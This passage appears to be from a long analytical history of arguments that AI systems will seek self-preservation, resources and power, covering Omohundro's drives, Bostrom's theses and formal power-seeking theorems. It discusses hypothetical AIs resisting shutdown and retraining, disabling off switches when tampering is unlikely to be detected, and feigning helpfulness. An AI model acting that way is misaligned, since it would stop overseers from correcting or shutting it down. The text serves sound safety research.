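Goertzel's prediction about AIs that rewrite themselves rested on a theory of mind that he called a hypothesis, and he said that nobody could yet calculate the probabilities. He had better evidence on self-preservation. He thought that an AI could in theory do without a separate goal of keeping itself healthy, since it could value itself for the good it did. In practice, he and his colleagues found that their early prototypes needed one. A prototype had to treat using up all its memory as bad long before it could work out why this would be bad for other beings. Goertzel thought that a more developed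 AI might no longer need the goal. On this view, the least intelligent systems are the ones that need self-preservation as a final goal, which is nearly the opposite of the necessity claim.

That month on SL4, Goertzel compared an AI's goal system to the weather, whose stability people had liked to argue about informally until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He expected intuitions about the stability of goals to be no more reliable, and thought the real study of it would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied on 3 May that an AI is an intelligent being that makes choices. He wrote that people who see a mind's self-improvement as random drift will miss "the forces that make it more than random drift".

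An AI can keep its goals stable by choice only if it notices when they change. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of altering its final goal without noticing. After a thousand rewrites, it has a 37% chance of still having the original goal. If careful checking cuts the risk to one in a million per rewrite, that chance rises to 99.9%. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the AI to check, but neither he nor Goertzel could say how well the checking would work.

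### Goal system zero and universal instrumental values

Goertzel expected abstract values to outlast concrete ones. By 2008 two other writers had proposed that the most widely useful subgoals should be final goals. This proposal is the "ought" version of the final-value reading.

Richard Hollerith's "goal system zero" consists of two activities. The first is to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust. Hollerith thought this would probably mean becoming able to perform vast computations and sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to refine that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. Neither activity depends on what the process will eventually be used for.

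The best case for it resembles the argument for Yudkowsky's Interim Goal System. If we don't know what is worth doing, we can still stay safe and learn more, so that we are ready when we find out. One sympathetic reader added that human goals can't be trusted in the long run. If happiness were the goal, for example, everyone should want permanent artificial bliss, but most people don't.

This supports security and knowledge as subgoals, but not as final goals. A civilisation that wanted them as ends in themselves could always build another telescope or send another probe, and would have no other use for its resources. Even if it discovered what was worth doing, it would have no reason to act on the discovery unless doing so made it safer or better informed.

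Roko Mijic proposed that people should adopt as final goals whatever a supermajority of agents would pursue as subgoals. He called these "universal instrumental values" and included creativity among them. His main argument was that they are more objective than the usual lists of good things, such as health, pleasure and knowledge, because the number of agents that find something useful doesn't depend on who is counting. The usual lists may reflect the tastes of whoever wrote them. Mijic wanted to put transhumanist philosophy on a formal footing, but he thought it "far too dangerous" to use the theory to write an AI's goals.

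A reader identified only as Carl in the quoted exchange answered that different agents want power for different purposes. If one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible, each wants capabilities for agents that share its aim. Suppose each has 10 units of capability and cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. The first agent would reject a gift of 3 units for itself and 5 for its opponent. It would destroy 6 of its opponent's units, even though this reduces the total from 20 to 14.

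Mijic replied that he had meant each agent "considered in isolation". But this leaves open whose power a person should value after adopting power as a final goal. The theory recommends a kind of selfishness if it is the person's own power, and something neither of Carl's agents wants if it is everyone's.

### "Invisible Frameworks"

Yudkowsky replied on 22 August 2008 in the essay *Invisible Frameworks*. He first objected to the word "universal", arguing that no action appeals to every possible mind. Whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose only rule is never to press it. He granted that, given some way of weighting the possible minds, a supermajority would press certain buttons, such as one labelled "Give me free energy". Mijic's proposal needs only a supermajority, so this objection affects its name more than its content.

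The second objection is more serious. Most agents find travel useful, so by Mijic's rule people should value driving for itself and drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky thought Mijic hadn't noticed this because he had considered only subgoals that humans find attractive, such as creativity. Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who takes the car keys to go and buy chocolate, then no longer has any reason to have them after hearing that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop.

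Turning a means into an end also counts its value twice. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to you, driving gets it with probability 0.9, and walking to a nearer shop gets it for certain. As means, driving is worth 9 and walking is worth 10, so you walk. If you then start to value driving as an end too, at 9, it is worth 18 in total, so you drive and are less likely to get the chocolate. After the earthquake, driving is still worth 9 as an end, so you go anyway.

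Mijic could have added a rule that excludes driving, but he would have needed a reason for the rule. If the reason was that aimless driving is a waste of time, he would be relying on some other idea of what is worthwhile.

Yudkowsky's third objection was that Mijic cared what most agents do because he already preferred what is universal. Mijic was judging new values by that preference, which he had overlooked because he never questioned it. "How many agents do this?" has an objective answer once someone has settled how to count agents and actions, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" Yudkowsky imagined creatures, the Pebblesorters, that care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They object to a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 times 13. That is an objective fact, but people don't care about it. A machine that wants paperclips would be just as indifferent to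 the fact that most agents like to travel.

Mijic first replied that Yudkowsky was setting an impossible standard. If a theory is objectively right only when every possible mind accepts it, a program that always prints "I disagree" would refute any theory. Mijic thought other tests, "rooted in reality itself", could still single out some values as special. Later in the discussion he decided the criticism was largely correct, because finding universality compelling is itself a preference. He thought it might still be possible to define a standard set of values objectively, "but quite frankly, who cares?"

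Another reader complained that Yudkowsky had settled the matter years before, with the sentence in *Creating Friendly AI* about magical powers. That sentence explains why an AI with some other goal needn't pursue a convergent subgoal. But Mijic asked whether people ought to choose such subgoals as their goals, and Yudkowsky needed the argument about frameworks to answer that. Neither argument shows that a mind couldn't have efficacy as its final goal. A programmer could give it that goal, just as they could give it the goal of driving around forever.

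### Nick Land's version

Land, the philosopher behind the 2026 argument that selection will make intelligence itself the goal, had gone further than Hollerith or Mijic. His blog essay "Against Orthogonality", quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside and intelligence merely serves them. Land rejected this. He pointed out that even supporters of the thesis accept that advanced intelligence brings some drives with it, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which Omohundro had described. He thought these drives were the only real final goals, and that the greatest of them was the drive to become more intelligent.

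His main reason was that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. There is some truth in this, since people want sex and exploration for their own sakes, but they also want children, status and revenge. Evolutionary history therefore points to a great variety of final goals, of which more intelligence is at most one. It also doesn't show that a mind with a final goal will drop it for one of its own subgoals, because these desires evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, not because they served a goal our ancestors already had.

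One reader made a different objection. Even if self-preservation is the only real final goal, an AI that wants to preserve a self that makes sure there are paperclips will behave just like an AI whose final goal is paperclips.

In another essay, Land imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thought that refusing the pill would mean trusting something over intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, which he considered self-contradictory.

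But Gandhi can use his intelligence to decide whether to take the pill. Suppose he counts the good he would do without it as 1, and the pill would make him three times as effective but with a 40% chance that he loses his values. If losing them would make him harmless but useless, the pill is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and he should take it. If he would instead promote violence just as effectively, the pill is worth 1.8 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, and he should refuse. He could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what would count as an improvement in his values, as one of Land's critics suggested.

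A more sympathetic reader took the pill to stand for thinking in general, which changes people's values as it makes them more intelligent. The critic replied that some people think hard about ethics and decide to keep the values they have. The sympathetic reader thought that both Land and the orthogonality thesis were wrong, and that a mind's values are only partly independent of its intelligence.

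A defender of Land listed a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, in that order. Curiosity and the desire for complexity increase along the list, so the defender expected them to keep increasing in minds more intelligent than ours. But everything on the list except the thermostat evolved, and Yudkowsky raised the same objection when Lorrey cited apes and dolphins. Chess programs have gone from weak to unbeatable without becoming curious about anything, although the defender could say that their intelligence is too narrow to count.

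Defenders also argue that intelligence ought to be the final goal. One wrote that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless because paperclips are "dead residue", whereas growing intelligence is the only known process that can generate new value. This argument would not sway a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, an objection Yudkowsky had already raised against Mijic's argument. It might persuade people, but if intelligence matters because it generates new value, then the new value is the end and intelligence is still a means.

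## 2007 to 2014: Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergence thesis

Land took his list of drives from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Self-Aware Systems, a company in Palo Alto. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) presented the argument more directly, as an answer to the idea that an AI with a harmless goal will be harmless.

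Omohundro's usual example was a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. In a conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, such a robot would "basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

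In the talk, he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The goal could be anything, and the system could use neural networks, theorem provers or any other method. But the definition excludes many systems, including ordinary chess programs, which search through possible moves and cannot represent a power cable. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot can represent plugs and roboticists, and its goal is to win games that take place in the world. He expected every system discussed at the conference to become like this once it was powerful enough, but that is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from the definition.

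### From a goal to the drives

The drive to self-improvement arises because a one-time loss can bring a lasting gain. Suppose the robot plays ten games a day and wins half of them. If it stopped playing for twenty days to rewrite its search algorithm, it would win 60% afterwards. Over 1,000 days it would win 5,000 games without the rewrite and 980 × 6 = 5,880 with it. If its owners are going to retire it after 100 days, the rewrite would leave it with 480 wins instead of 500, so it should keep playing. The rewrite increases its total wins only if the robot has more than 120 days left when it starts.

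Rewriting its own design is also risky for the robot, because a mistake that altered its goal would spoil its whole future, as judged by its current goal. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study their design closely before changing it. He also expected them to state their goals explicitly, so that later versions would have a record of what they were supposed to be improving.

He expected them to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximising the average value of some such function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $10 in petrol, this person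 is back where they started after three trips and $30 poorer. Competitors and natural selection tend to remove such preferences, but only where somebody is already exploiting them. He thought a self-improving AI would look for every weakness in itself that anyone might ever exploit.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Omohundro's paper as one of five predictions. They object in *AI prediction case study 5* that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. One reason is that real agents can only be approximately rational, as Omohundro had said. If the traveller expects to go round the circle once a year for ten years, he will lose $300, so spending $1,000 to sort out his preferences would be a waste. Omohundro allowed for this by saying that an AI would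 remove its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive", which means it would become more rational only as far as the benefits justify the expense.

The remaining drives require much less than perfect rationality. The robot only has to see that it can't win games if it is unplugged. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will want to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. Den Otter had made the first half of this argument in 1999.

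The robot protects its utility function for a similar reason. Suppose someone wants the robot to care about checkers too, and it foresees that it would then play five games of chess a day instead of ten. It judges this by the function it has now, which gives checkers no value, so it resists. In the talk, Omohundro mentioned three exceptions:

- The function may refer to itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero will do best by changing what is stored.
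- The function may take up so much memory that it is worth deleting parts the agent never expects to use.
- An agent may gain from adding a desire for revenge and letting others see it, because they will then be afraid to attack. Omohundro credited this one to Carl Shulman.

He later added that an agent might accept a change of goals to avoid something worse. For instance, a defeated military system might agree to give up some of its goals if it would otherwise be destroyed.

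The robot may also have a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can add to the number without playing. But if its goal is to win actual games, a false count doesn't help it, and it has a reason to protect the register from tampering.

Finally, the robot will want space, time, matter and usable energy, as well as money for chess books and tutors. It could get these by trading, but also by breaking into computers and robbing banks. The expected utility theorem doesn't help establish this drive, because it puts no limit on what a utility function can value. Omohundro needs a separate premise, that more resources usually make better outcomes possible. This premise is plausible for a robot that wants to win as many games as it can, but much less so for one that wants to win a single game against a beginner.

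### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro predicts in his abstract that the drives will appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", but he also describes them as tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". The second description implies that the necessity claim is false, because if designers can counteract the drives, a highly intelligent system without them is possible. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) also grants that the drives don't apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems. His claim is about what will happen if designers don't counteract the drives.

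Omohundro didn't think restraining an AI from outside would be enough. Designers might deny it access to its own code, but if changing the code would serve its goals, it will "treat any barriers as problems to solve". Thompson had suggested nearly the same thing in September 2000, but without the condition about goals.

Designers might instead give the AI a revulsion to rewriting its own code. Omohundro thought the AI would get around that too, perhaps by building a separate agent to run the improved program. But it would do this because the revulsion covers only one way of becoming more capable, and the AI still wants the extra capability. If it disliked becoming more capable by any means, it would have no reason to build the other agent. Designers would find it difficult to specify that broader dislike without leaving out some means.

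Omohundro's own remedy was to include cooperative goals in the utility function and back them up with laws. This works only if the penalty for causing harm is larger than anything the chess robot could gain by it, and a more capable robot could gain more. Suppose a win is worth 1 to the robot and harming a person is worth −1,000. If the robot expects 500 more wins from fighting off the roboticist, fighting is worth 500 − 1,000 = −500, so the robot lets itself be unplugged. If it expects 50,000 more wins, fighting is worth 49,000, so it fights.

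### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the subject into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he meant, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

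Bostrom allowed some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked. Bostrom thought that a goal of counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

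Some philosophers think that certain goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom replied that even if this is irrational, the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in the sense Bostrom meant. He argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever it takes to understand them.

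In the 2000 debate, Yudkowsky had told Zero Powers that a superintelligence would discard its initial goals if there was an objective morality. On Bostrom's view, it might keep them even then. A critic could say that an agent that can't understand moral facts isn't fully intelligent, but its skill at planning would still make it dangerous.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several instrumental values would, once attained, make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He took this to imply that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This inference from what is useful to what agents will do assumes that agents notice what is useful and act on it. He thought that more intelligent agents would be more likely to notice.

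"Many" is weaker than "almost any intelligent agent", the phrase Bostrom had used to introduce the thesis a few lines earlier. Readers who remember the earlier phrase will expect more from the thesis than its official wording supports.

In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) treats the two men's work as a single theory. Bostrom wrote that his underlying idea was the same as Omohundro's but that his treatment differed in some substantial ways. One difference is how much attention he gave to the conditions under which a convergent value stops being useful.

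### The five convergent values

**Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. This reason to survive disappears when the goal will soon be settled, or when someone else will pursue it just as well. Bostrom pointed out that software can make exact copies of itself, so it may not care what happens to any particular copy. The survival of some agent with the same goal would matter more. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2001 with the visitor from Aldebaran.

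**Goal-content integrity.** An agent that keeps its present final goal is more likely to work for that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent changes. Bostrom thought this was in a sense more basic than survival. He listed four situations in which an agent might change its goal anyway. It might want to win the trust of others who can inspect its goals, for example by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake. It might want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or storing part of the goal might take more resources than that part is ever likely to justify. People also knowingly change their goals. For example, someone who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

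**Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort, and an agent that can consult a reliable expert may not need it. Some agents also want to remain ignorant of certain things. Bostrom's example of an animal with no further use for intelligence was the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

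Here Bostrom disagreed with Omohundro. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, it has little reason to make its beliefs consistent. But Bostrom expected an agent to value its own intelligence very highly if it had a fairly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since it might then be able to shape the whole future.

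**Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what an agent wants, but a technology that is better for one agent may be worse for another. Mechanised looms made more cloth, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have been right that the looms would make their skills worthless. Even a superintelligence without rivals could decide not to develop a technology because it had no use for it, would need too many resources to develop it, valued avoiding it, or had promised not to. It might also fear that the technology would make a rebellion easier if its control weakened.

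**Resource acquisition.** People often gather wealth for status, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence with nobody to impress would still have reason to acquire more than a modest amount. A single spacecraft that can build copies of itself is enough to start colonising a large part of the universe. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from other planets to build defences, or computers to plan how best to use its own planet.

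Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips may not limit the resources an agent seeks. Suppose an agent has made them and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted. Each recount cuts the remaining chance of error to a tenth of what it was. The first recount adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.09, and the third 0.009. If recounting has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop, and it can always use more computers for recounting. But if it treats each recount as being as bad as losing 0.05 percentage points, it stops after two.

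The argument for unlimited acquisition depends on extra resources taking almost no effort to obtain. Bostrom accepted that it may not apply to agents that cannot easily get resources or turn them into something useful. It may also fail where rivals have already taken everything within reach. He wrote that competition between several superintelligences complicates the argument in ways nobody fully understood.

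### An agent with a shutdown date

Omohundro said the drives don't apply to an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but they do apply if the goal includes a date. Suppose an agent's only final goal is to run until noon on 31 December and then shut down. Success is worth 1, and stopping earlier or later is worth 0. On 1 December the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its operators will turn it off early. If they don't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that they will find it so useful that they keep it running past noon.

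If the agent does nothing, it succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Disabling the off switch until noon would raise this to 0.8, and making sure nobody can cancel the shutdown would raise it to 0.95. The agent wants to stop existing after a month, but it has reasons to protect itself only until noon on the last day. It also has a reason to protect its goal until then, because an agent that no longer wanted to shut down might not do so.

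The agent might still leave the off switch alone. Suppose the operators notice tampering with probability *d*, and turn the agent off at once if they do. Tampering is then worth 0.8(1 − *d*), which is more than 0.76 only if *d* is below 5%. The agent shouldn't take a greater risk of early shutdown than the one it is trying to remove.

A small change to the goal can greatly change what the agent has reason to do. If it only wants to be off by noon on 31 December, an early shutdown suits it, and it has no reason to protect itself. If it wants to stay off forever from noon onwards, it has reason to prevent anyone from restarting it. It could delete its backups or leave machines behind to guard the switch. By Bostrom's argument about defences, these machines might need a lot of resources, even though the agent that built them would no longer exist.

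### Is "drive" the right word?

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower may or may not resist. Filling in tax returns helps people with a wide range of goals, but nobody would normally say people have a drive to do it.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected to Bostrom's term as well. He argued that an agent that chooses every action to maximise expected utility has no drives or goals apart from its utility function. What Omohundro called "basic AI drives" and Bostrom called "instrumental goals" are things the agent does when they raise expected utility. "These are actions, not drives or goals", Hibbard wrote, and he preferred to call them "unintended instrumental actions".

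Hibbard thought the word "drive" might lead people to imagine these behaviours as "independent of and in conflict with the agent's utility function". If an AI spies on people because of a drive, its designers will look for an opposing force to hold it back, but if it spies because that action scored well under its utility function, they need to change the function. Hibbard argued that if people prefer a future in which AIs don't spy, lie or manipulate, some utility function expresses that preference, and an AI that maximises it won't have a hidden urge to spy. But he thought people couldn't adequately describe their values in rules, so he wanted AIs to learn them statistically.

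Omohundro could accept nearly all of Hibbard's objection, which corrects a misleading picture of the argument without weakening it. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency, derived it from the utility function and proposed to counteract it through that function. The idea wasn't new on the Extropians list either, where Yudkowsky had written in September 2000 that subgoals have "no independent desirability".

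It is also less accurate for real machines than for ideal ones, and one of Hibbard's own programs shows why. In 1980 he wrote a program to play Othello, a board game in which players often run short of legal moves. It scored each position by adding up several features, and learned from experience how much weight to give each one. When Hibbard added a feature for the number of legal moves it had minus the number its opponent had, the program improved greatly, and after that nobody in his department could beat it.

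Having more available moves is useful only as a means of winning, but the program scored it separately. It would therefore have given credit for extra moves even in a position where they did not help, unless it could search far enough ahead to correct the mistake. An ideal maximiser would not need such a score, but a machine with limited computing power may, and it would then have something rather like a drive.

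### The claim of 2000 and the later thesis

Thompson's question was whether getting round limits on efficacy is an essential part of superior intelligence. If the answer is taken to be yes without exception, his claim and the later ones compare as follows:

| | Thompson, 2000 | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the seeking? | A superior intelligence, because it is one | A system with a goal, once it is powerful enough | An agent that can work out what serves its final goal |
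| All systems or most? | All | Almost all, unless designers counteract it | "Many", over a wide range of goals and situations |
| Where does the motive come from? | Intelligence itself | The utility function | The final goal and the agent's situation |
| Is the final goal threatened? | Yes, the AI may escape it like any other limit | No, the AI usually protects it | No, the AI usually protects it |
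| What would count against the claim? | One highly intelligent system that leaves a removable limit alone | Powerful systems with ordinary goals and no safeguards that don't develop the drives | Evidence that few goals benefit, or that able agents often don't pursue what would benefit them |

Yudkowsky rejected Thompson's claim by distinguishing supergoals from subgoals, and the later thesis depends on the same distinction. A subgoal can't override the goal it serves, but Omohundro and Bostrom argued that the same subgoal can serve a great many different goals. Both presented this as a prediction, and neither proposed, as Mijic had, that such subgoals should become anyone's final goals.

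In practice, the two claims often imply the same behaviour. If operators cut off an AI's internet access, Thompson and Omohundro would both expect it to look for a way back online.

They would need different solutions, though. If intelligence itself undermines goals, giving an AI a good goal provides no lasting protection. On the later thesis, the AI will try to keep a good goal, but it will also try to keep one that its designers got wrong, as Yudkowsky had feared in 2002.

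Such a mistake may also be hard to see. Bostrom described an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, in a situation where the best way to get more digits is to help people. It would behave just like an AI that cared about them. If it later found that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

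## Theorems on power and randomly chosen goals

Bostrom claimed that the same few subgoals serve "a wide range of final goals", but he had no way of counting goals, so his argument could not establish whether that range was 60% of them or 99.9%. From 2016 onwards, several researchers built mathematical models in which they could prove when an agent would take resources or keep its options open, and in some cases for what share of goals it would do so.

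### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources, which the agent can move between regions. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and always follows the plan with the highest total value.

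Suppose an agent makes paperclips in a factory and has no preference about what happens to a nearby forest. Every optimal plan takes resources from the forest if two conditions hold. The harvest must yield more resources than it uses, as when solar panels collect more energy than it took to build them. The agent must also be able to make more paperclips with the extra resources than without them. If the factory can make 100 paperclips on its own and 130 by burning wood, both conditions can hold, in which case the agent fells trees.

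The agent may harvest the forest even if it cares about the forest a little. If the best and worst states of the forest differ by the equivalent of 20 paperclips, the agent still harvests, because it gains 30. If they differ by 50, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may spare the trees.

But an agent that cares about a region may still change it. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and ruins the bit for good, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it cares about some regions more than others. If it doesn't care about the region where people live, it burns all the bits there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If it does care about that region, it burns some of the bits and turns the others into 1s, leaving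 at most one 0. In both cases, people who wanted a mixture of 0s and 1s don't get it.

In this model, an agent that mines asteroids will also strip the Earth if doing so yields more resources than it uses up and the agent can use the surplus. Plentiful resources in space are therefore not enough to make it leave humanity alone, though some critics had argued they would be. The agent does trade with people, as other critics expected, but only while trade yields more than force.

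The agent in these proofs finds the best plan no matter how hard the search is. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their model can't show when an agent with limited computing power would start to behave like this.

### Power as an average over goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built resources into their model. Turner, Smith and colleagues did not include them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, conference version 2021). They used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing an action in each one. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is a game screen and the actions are the directions the player can move.

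A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number, much like the list in Bostrom's RatioBot. A discount rate *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. At *γ* = 0.5, each step of delay halves a reward's value. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more discounted reward. Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed, varied the reward function, and asked which actions are optimal for most goals.

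They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state *s* onwards when the reward function is *R*. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)] over many reward functions *R*.

The definition of POWER subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanent state, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can move to any of three permanent states has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers, because the agent chooses the best state. With *n* permanent states to choose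 from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

This measure is close to efficacy, except that it averages over goals the agent doesn't have. A person who learns to pick locks gains POWER even if there is no door they want to open. Turner and colleagues left open the question of when gaining POWER would disempower others.

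The best policy may be one that no real agent could find. Some policy picks next week's winning lottery ticket, but its existence doesn't give anyone the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore sketched a second version of the measure, based on the policies an agent would come up with. Suppose one door leads to two rooms that anyone can find, while another leads to one obvious room and two hidden behind a password that nobody could guess. By the main definition, the second door leads to more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. By the second version of the measure, that door leads to only 1/2.

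### Counting the goals

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The first shuts the machine down permanently. The second opens a hallway to a laboratory, a library and a workshop, and the machine will stay for good in whichever room it enters. The machine is patient, so only the final outcome matters to it. It assigns the four outcomes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and each outcome, including shutdown, is best in six of them. In the 18 orders (75%) where shutdown is not best, a room is, so the machine presses the second button.

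The theorems reach results like this by swapping values. For example, shutdown is best in the order shutdown 4, laboratory 3, library 2 and workshop 1. Swapping the values of shutdown and the laboratory makes the laboratory best, and swapping shutdown with the library or the workshop gives two more orders in which a room is best. Each of the 6 orders in which shutdown is best yields three such orders, and all 18 are different. With 99 rooms, each yields 99, and the share of orders in which a room is best rises to 99%.

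Turner and colleagues proved a more general result about agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. It applies when the outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, so that swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. For any reward function, they consider every way of permuting its rewards among the states. Each permutation that makes the smaller set better can be paired with a different one that makes the larger set better, so the larger set is better under at least as many permutations as the smaller.

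If the goal is fixed and the machine values shutdown at 4, the laboratory at 3, the library at 2 and the workshop at 1, it presses the first button. Adding another 96 rooms makes no difference as long as it values each of them below 4. The result therefore holds for most goals, not all. The theorems describe tendencies across many goals, "not facts about any fixed agent" (*The Veto Variable*, 2026). Yudkowsky made the same point about convergent subgoals in 2001.

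With some other fixed goals, the machine always avoids shutdown. For example, if it values the library at 4 and shutdown at 3, it avoids shutdown even though shutdown is its second choice. Designers who want it to accept shutdown have to make it value shutdown above every room it can reach, and with 99 rooms they could easily overlook one.

Counting orders also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, which matters if reaching the rooms is risky. Suppose the hallway has a 30% chance of collapsing and leaving the machine with 0. Trying to reach a room worth 4 is then worth 2.8 on average.

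| Value of shutdown | Number of orders | Choice if the hallway is safe | Choice if it may collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 3 | 6 | A room | Shutdown |
| 2 | 6 | A room | A room |
| 1 | 6 | A room | A room |

The share of orders that favour the rooms falls from 75% to 50%. The theorem doesn't cover the risky version, because a guaranteed shutdown is no longer a copy of anything behind the second button. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy.

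### What the theorem implies about behaviour

Shutdown is not special in this count, since the machine also ends up somewhere other than the library in 18 of the 24 orders. A patient robot with a randomly chosen goal tends not to settle in any particular spot. It can pass through the middle of a room on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown entirely to end up anywhere else. This is why Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid being switched off. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of other outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most are nothing like the game's own score.

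A machine that cared only about its next state would instead compare shutdown with the hallway. If its rewards were chosen at random, each option would be better half the time.

Even a patient agent may do better by choosing the option with less POWER. Suppose a traveller can take a bus to a main station with trains to three towns, or to a local station with trains to two of them. The main station has a POWER of 3/4 and the local one 2/3. But if the local station is on the more direct route to its two towns, it is the better choice for two of the three towns. Turner and colleagues give a small MDP with these figures. In other cases there may be no answer to which option gives more power, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) emphasises that this limits prediction.

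An optimal agent doesn't usually hoard POWER either. The machine has a POWER of 3/4 in the hallway, and this falls to 1/2 when it enters a room. In the explanatory post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner compares this to earning money in order to spend it. An agent that always kept as many options open as possible would stay in the hallway, which is rarely where it most wants to be. The theorem therefore supports the idea that an AI would resist being switched off more than the idea that it would gather resources without end.

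The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can see the whole state. Turner and colleagues cautioned that many real tasks don't meet these conditions and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AIs will seek power. They noted that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random, but thought it might still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

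### Agents that are not optimal

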